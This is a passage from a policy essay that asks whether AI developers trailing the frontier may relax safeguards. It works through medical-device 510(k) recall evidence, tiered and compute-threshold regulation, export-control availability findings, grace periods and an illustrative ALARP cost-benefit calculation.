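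Far more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval, so that figure alone doesn't show that 510(k) devices are more likely to be recalled. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) compared recall rates in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval*. They followed 28,246 devices from the 510(k) route and 310 from premarket approval between 2008 and 2017. Companies recalled 10.7% of the 510(k) devices and 27.1% of the premarket approval devices. The FDA reserves premarket approval for more dangerous devices, so this difference doesn't show that lighter review makes devices safer. Neither study shows how the same device would have fared under the other route.

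A third study is more useful on moving baselines. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues examined 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127, and 56 of those (44%) used a predicate that had itself had such a recall. Compared with a matched group, devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall of their own (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

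Some of that difference may arise because certain kinds of device are hard to make safely, regardless of which earlier products they are matched to. But we would also expect such a difference if new products inherit the faults of the products they match. A company can keep using a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it.

#### Long chains of equivalence

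In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, which the company recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial showing that it was safe and effective. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, among them old metal-on-metal hips that had gone out of use after high failure rates.

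In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) also traced a whole class of products, 61 mesh devices, back to two devices from 1985 and 1996. The manufacturer of the 1996 device had recalled it in 1999, but its descendants stayed on the market. They found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. In 2019 the FDA ordered companies to stop selling mesh for this use.

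These are case studies of products that went badly wrong, so they show how a chain of equivalence can fail but not how often. Nearly nine in ten of the 510(k) devices that Dubin and colleagues followed had no recall. Each device in a chain may be close to the one before it and still be far from the first. If nobody ever tested the first device, even being close to it is weak evidence of safety.

The EU Code's relief for similar models has the same weakness, because its older reference models never had to go through the full risk process, much like medical devices from before 1976. But an AI model comparable to a recalled hip implant would probably fail the Code's other conditions for a safe reference.

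### Which existing product sets the standard?

GAMAB, the 510(k) route and the companies' clauses all compare a new product with old ones, but they differ in which old product counts. Suppose three developers have released similar AI models that block 95%, 80% and 60% of dangerous requests, and a fourth developer is about to release its own.

If the developer has to match the best of them, its model must block at least 95%. The standard can then rise but never fall, provided that people measure it correctly. If the developer may choose its own reference, as a device maker largely can, it has a commercial reason to choose the model that blocks 60%. And if a small shortfall still counts as equivalent, it might release a model that blocks 58%, which the next developer could use as its reference. If a rule lets companies relax their safeguards because a rival is careless, the weakest model also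 affects the safeguards on the other two.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards as stringent as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make that possible. It doesn't specify whether the baseline means the best current practice, which would make the commitment work like GAMAB, or whatever the least careful developer does, which would make it work like the weaker clauses.

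The medical evidence is a better guide to AI accidents than to misuse. A faulty hip resembles a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, so the recall studies give developers good reason not to treat a rival's faults as an acceptable standard for accidents. But the history of medical devices doesn't test the claim that attackers will simply switch to another product. For misuse, the 510(k) route shows only how far "equivalent" can drift when companies choose the comparison. AI developers have even more freedom, because under their own frameworks they usually judge equivalence themselves, while device makers have to persuade the FDA.

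## Which rules could take a follower's position into account?

To keep AI companies from deciding for themselves when a rival's model justifies weaker safeguards, the law could ignore rivals' models altogether. It could instead take those models into account but limit which safeguard duties can be relaxed, who decides and how long the relief lasts.

### One floor for every dangerous model

The simplest rule requires the same safeguards for every model above a capability threshold, no matter who reached it first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* comes close to proposing this. It recommends setting limits with a margin of safety, because nobody can estimate the risks precisely. The margin should be wider for open-weight models, whose capabilities might have to stay about halfway to the level of a human expert.

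The margin also affects how a regulator reads test results. Suppose a policy lets a model raise novices' success rate at a dangerous task by up to 10 percentage points, and a study estimates the rise at 8 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 14. The model passes if the regulator uses the 8-point estimate but fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. When the interval includes the limit, the paper recommends a larger study.

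Other industries have floors of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the American aviation standard that failures preventing a safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A rival's crashes don't entitle a manufacturer to a looser limit. An AI floor would be cruder, because it would use a model's capability as a stand-in for risk and could miss outside factors, such as who the likely attackers are.

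With a floor, the regulator doesn't have to find out what safeguards rivals use, and the rule gives no company a reason to welcome a rival's carelessness. The main drawback is that a floor can require safeguards that achieve little. A developer that matched GLM-5.3 in October 2026 might have to withhold its weights even though anyone could already download a similar model. A regulator could reduce this problem by raising the threshold for everyone once defences had improved, for example after software companies had fixed the flaws that such models find. This would benefit leaders as well as followers.

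### Tiers by distance from the frontier

In the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, a developer's precautions depend on how its open-weight model compares with the best closed models.

| Open-weight model's capability | Recommended measures |
| --- | --- |
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
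| Level with them | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry |

Tse and colleagues don't define "well below", so Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was close to Mythos Preview but well behind Mythos 5, could arguably belong in either of the lower two tiers. Their framework also covers only models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous skills, which would exclude many models in the lightest tier.

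The same framework has a second scale, which rates a model's danger by where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can absorb the harm. An open-weight model's capabilities include whatever a well-equipped team could get out of it by retraining, so it crosses a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Each model falls into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, provided that even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. The developer should stage or restrict access in the yellow zone and suspend the release in the red zone.

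The two scales can conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best closed model scores 90 on a measure of hacking skill and a follower's open-weight model scores 55. The danger threshold is 60 for closed models and 45 for open ones. The follower's model is over the threshold for open models, so the developer should restrict access. But it is well below the frontier, so the developer need only run simplified tests, which might not reveal that the model is over the threshold.

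Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases, and they ask developers to review the release threshold periodically. The tiers make this problem worse, because a model of a given strength moves into a lighter tier whenever the closed frontier advances. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers for open-weight models, but bases them on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, so a developer wouldn't get lighter treatment just because someone else had released a stronger model.

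#### Why concentrate on the frontier?

There is a good case for concentrating rules on leaders even if followers add more than a little risk. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify frontier developers that volunteer for oversight. In return, those developers would get protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Ball would start at the frontier partly because new capabilities are most likely to appear there first, when society is least prepared for them. He adds that few companies work there, so a government can oversee them without a huge increase in staff and expertise, and that those companies tend to set an example for the rest of the industry.

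The point about government capacity is especially persuasive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluating thousands of open-weight models as an unsolved problem. Platforms such as Hugging Face struggle even to find and remove models that break their content rules, and testing what a model can do after someone has tampered with it takes a lot of computing power. A small team of government testers would learn more from examining fifteen leading models thoroughly than a thousand superficially.

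These are reasons to look at the frontier first, but they don't imply that a capability needs fewer safeguards when it reaches a follower five months later. Ball himself values oversight of the frontier partly as a "preview" of what many more people, including malicious ones, will soon be able to use. The preview is of little use if the rules lapse just as those people get access. A regulator with few staff could instead watch both the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. That would add only a handful of models, and would have included GLM-5.3.

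#### Fixed and moving compute thresholds

A law could define the frontier by training computation, as the EU does, but let the threshold rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models fixed and rising thresholds would each cover. They projected growth in AI computing power and assumed developers would keep dividing it between large and small models much as before.

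The forecast was for 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26, the threshold in California and New York, the median was 81. These are running totals, so subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives a rough count of new models, which is easier to compare with a moving threshold.

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
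| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

A regulator with a fixed threshold would face more new models every year, while one with a moving threshold could plan for about 15 a year. The forecasts are uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 35 models for the moving threshold in 2028. The underlying database includes only notable models, so more models may exceed the fixed thresholds than forecast.

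A threshold that moves with the largest training run keeps the number of covered models steady by exempting models that are no less dangerous than before. Kumar and Manning report that training runs have been growing about four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold, in about 18 months a model that matches today's largest run would be less than a tenth the size of the largest run at that time, and so would be exempt.

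A follower could fall outside the tenfold band sooner, because better methods would let it match an old model with less computation. If methods become four times as efficient each year, which is close to the rate Ball gives, a follower one year behind needs only a quarter of the computation the leader used. The largest run has grown 4.5-fold in that year, so the follower's run is an eighteenth of its size and falls outside the band. On these assumptions, the band covers followers up to about nine and a half months behind, which includes the closest open-weight developers of 2026. A band limited to runs within a factor of about three of the largest would cover only six to eight new models a year, but it would exclude any follower more than about five months behind.

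Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of computation or from a model's position relative to the frontier. The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, which doesn't change when someone trains a larger one. A moving threshold is therefore a sensible way for a regulator to choose which models to examine most closely, but a poor way to decide which ones can do without safeguards.

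Ball objects even to moving thresholds. Developers update their models almost weekly, and many thresholds did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which were clearly at the frontier but got much of their ability from a later stage of training. He would regulate companies instead, including all their models and internal practices. That would avoid arguments over what counts as a new model, but a small company that matched the leader could escape the rules, depending on how the law defined a frontier company.

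### The same safeguards, with less testing

The EU Code's relief for similar models cuts some of the outside scrutiny but leaves a developer's safeguards in place. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for reducing the burden of testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office but write in a personal capacity. Under EU law, a regulator's demands must be proportionate. A required test must provide useful information about the risk, be no more burdensome than any equally effective test, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit.

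In their example, a regulator wants to know whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that gives the model the section of code containing the flaw. If the model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so testing could stop there. If it succeeds, the regulator might move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or to CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most.

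Mougan and colleagues would also weigh the burden against the developer's size and capacity, so a small follower might be allowed to run a cheaper test than a large leader with a similar model.

This approach saves the most for followers whose models are weak. A follower that had nearly caught up would pass the cheap test and then have to take the expensive ones. It could instead save money by adding the safeguards without waiting for proof that its model is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. It would still have to test the safeguards, since GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview had similar hacking skills but very different protection.

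An earlier assessment can also go out of date, as Moonshot's rapid progress after Kimi K3 showed. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model whenever its developer makes a material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A follower would struggle to rule out such differences between its model and a rival's closed one. But a mistake would do less damage here than under a rule that relaxed safeguards, because the protections would stay in place even if the two models differed.

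### Relief after a public finding

A stricter version of the moving baseline would have a public body, rather than the developer, make the comparison. A follower could ask for lighter misuse safeguards only after that body had found that the same capability was available without safeguards and that nobody could withdraw it. The follower would still have to keep its safeguards against accidents and loss of control.

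American export law has a similar procedure. The US government requires licences to export certain goods and technologies for national security reasons, but the controls achieve little if buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a company can submit evidence and ask for relief. To grant it, the Secretary of Commerce must find that a comparable item is available in fact, from outside the United States, and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

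Several details would carry over well to AI:

- An item ordinarily doesn't count as available to a friendly country if buyers can get it only under a licence from another country that cooperates on export controls. Similarly, a hacking model that only vetted users can reach wouldn't count as available without safeguards.
- To count as comparable, an item has to match the controlled one in several respects, including function, performance and service life. An AI regulator could require a match in every skill that matters to an attacker, and in how easy the model is to run.
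- A company can't use repeated licence requests to supply a country with small amounts that together defeat the control. An AI rule would need something similar to stop a series of slightly better models from each qualifying for relief.

As an equivalent to the requirement for a foreign source, a developer should also have to point to another developer's model, so that it can't use its own careless release to excuse the next one.

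The Secretary has four months to decide on a company's request, and the public notice is due within five. A developer that applied in October 2026 might wait until February 2027 for an answer and would have to keep its full safeguards until then. The delay is a real disadvantage in an industry where followers catch up in four to seven months, but a downloadable model would still be available when the decision came.

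The President can keep an export control on an item available abroad, but must actively negotiate with the governments concerned to end that availability. Negotiation could not recall the existing copies of GLM-5.3. A government could still ask websites to stop hosting a model, or press its developer to protect the next one. However, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that governments have no clear process for restricting open-weight releases.

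The United States briefly had an AI rule that depended on which models were openly available. According to MoFo's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to rescind the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so the exemption was never tested. The exemption resembled the EU Code's security exemption, since both relax controls on obtaining a model's weights when a better model is free to download. A rule that relaxed misuse safeguards would need more evidence, because its justification would also depend on whether the people a follower turns away would switch to another model.

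Publishing a finding could do harm by telling attackers which unprotected model to use. This matters most for biology, where a novice might never have heard of the model. The public body could keep the model's name confidential, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the decision.

AISI and CAISI already do some of the necessary testing on open-weight models. Estimating how many attackers can use a downloadable model would be harder, but a public body would have no commercial reason to overestimate that number.

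### A grace period

A rule could give followers the same duties as leaders but more time to meet them. Regulators often allow time before new duties begin. The American export rule on AI, for example, set its first compliance date about four months after publication. But that delay applied to leaders and followers alike, and none of the policies or laws discussed so far gives a developer extra time for being behind the leader.

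The main argument for taking a follower's position into account is that safeguards may get cheaper as leaders develop them and others copy the methods. But followers catch up quickly. If a leader reaches a dangerous capability in month 0 and followers are exempt from the safeguard duty until month 12, a follower that reaches the same capability before then would have no duty to safeguard it.

| Follower's lag | Time without the duty after its release |
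| --- | --- |
| 4 months | 8 months |
| 5 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 5 months |

For an open-weight model, delaying a safeguard duty by even a few months amounts to a full exemption. If the developer publishes the weights without effective protection before the duty begins, it can't recall them afterward.

For a closed model, the duty would eventually apply, but perhaps only once few people still used the model. Suppose the leader reaches a new level every six months, starting in month 0, each level has its own 12-month grace period, and the follower is always five months behind. The follower then releases models in months 5, 11 and 17. The duty on the first model begins in month 12 and the duty on the second in month 18, each a month after the follower has released a better model, so the duty never applies to its newest one.

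A much shorter grace period, such as three months from the leader's release, would avoid this but achieve almost nothing, because it would end before a typical open-weight follower released its model. Counting from the follower's own release would make the exemption longer still. Grace periods suit administrative duties, such as publishing a safety framework or setting up incident reporting, because a developer can complete these late without leaving a dangerous model in circulation.

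### Three followers under the five designs

To compare the designs, suppose three followers each release a model five months after the leader. The first follower's model matches a capability that others offer only with working safeguards, as Z.ai's nearly did in August 2026. The second's matches an open-weight model without safeguards, and the third's is far below any threshold for dangerous capabilities.

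| Design | Matches a protected capability | Matches an unprotected open-weight model | Far below the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single floor | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | No special safeguards |
| Tiers by distance | Standard tests if level with the best closed models, lighter ones if well below | Lighter tests if the open-weight model is well below the best closed ones | Simplified tests |
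| Less testing | Full safeguards and probably full tests, since it can't inspect the closed model | Full safeguards, but fewer tests if someone has properly assessed the open-weight model | A cheap screening test |
| Public finding | Full safeguards | Lighter misuse safeguards after the finding | No special safeguards |
| 12-month grace period | No special safeguards for seven months | No special safeguards for seven months | No special safeguards |

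The third follower, a startup with a weak model, has few duties under any of the designs. Its case is therefore a good reason to have a capability threshold, but not to excuse followers that have crossed it.

Only the public finding sets different safeguards for the first and second followers, which is the distinction that the substitution argument supports. Tiers by distance and the grace period could both give the first follower weaker duties, even though its model would be the first dangerous one that anyone could use freely.

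### How much would a follower have to spend?

A public finding would establish that attackers have an alternative, but not how far the follower may relax its safeguards. The British test of reasonable practicability could help decide that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that the test could help with catastrophic AI risks, where even a negligible chance of disaster seems to outweigh everything else. But without a finite estimate of the harm, the test would require every safeguard, however expensive.

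Suppose criminals would use a follower's unprotected model to cause £20 million of harm a year. A safeguard costing £9 million a year would stop 80% of that misuse and avert £16 million of the harm. The regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the harm averted, a multiple called the disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for this factor, so the three is invented, as are the other figures.

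If some of the people whom the safeguard stops would cause the same harm with another model, it averts less:

> harm averted = £16 million × share of blocked attackers who can't succeed elsewhere

| What attackers could use instead | Share who succeed elsewhere | Harm averted | Most the follower must spend | Verdict at £9 million | Verdict at £4 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only models with working safeguards | 0% | £16 million | £48 million | Must adopt | Must adopt |
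| An unprotected model that is hard to run | 50% | £8 million | £24 million | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| An unprotected model that is easy to run | 90% | £1.6 million | £4.8 million | May skip | Must adopt |

At £9 million, the follower may skip the safeguard only if more than about 81% of the blocked attackers would succeed elsewhere, so the existence of an unprotected model isn't enough by itself.

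Whether the follower must adopt the safeguard also depends on how quickly the safeguard gets cheaper. If the cost falls by 40% a year, it drops from £9 million to £5.4 million after one year and £3.2 million after two. The follower that could skip the safeguard at first would have to adopt it within two years, even though the rival's model was still available. Any relief should therefore expire or be reviewed regularly.

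Counting accidental harm can reverse this result. Suppose the same safeguard also prevents £2 million a year of accidental harm to the follower's own users. In the last row, the harm averted rises from £1.6 million to £3.6 million, and the most the follower must spend rises to £10.8 million. The safeguard costs £9 million, so the follower has to adopt it, whatever attackers can download.

The result also depends on the disproportion factor. With a factor of ten, the follower in the last row would have to spend up to £16 million, so it would need the safeguard at either price. With a factor of one, it could skip the safeguard even at £4 million. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the test to complex models in safety-critical work, describes it as requiring precautions until more would be "disproportionate", without the word "grossly". Leaving out that word could decide whether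 the follower needs the safeguard.

In practice, nobody would know these numbers precisely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and great uncertainty, and describes an alternative that tests each option against many plausible futures. Suppose the evidence shows only that between 60% and 95% of blocked attackers would succeed elsewhere. At 60%, the follower would have to spend up to £19.2 million, so it would need the £9 million safeguard. At 95%, the limit would fall to £2.4 million and it could leave the safeguard out. British law puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to omit a precaution, so a follower that couldn't narrow this range would have to adopt the safeguard.
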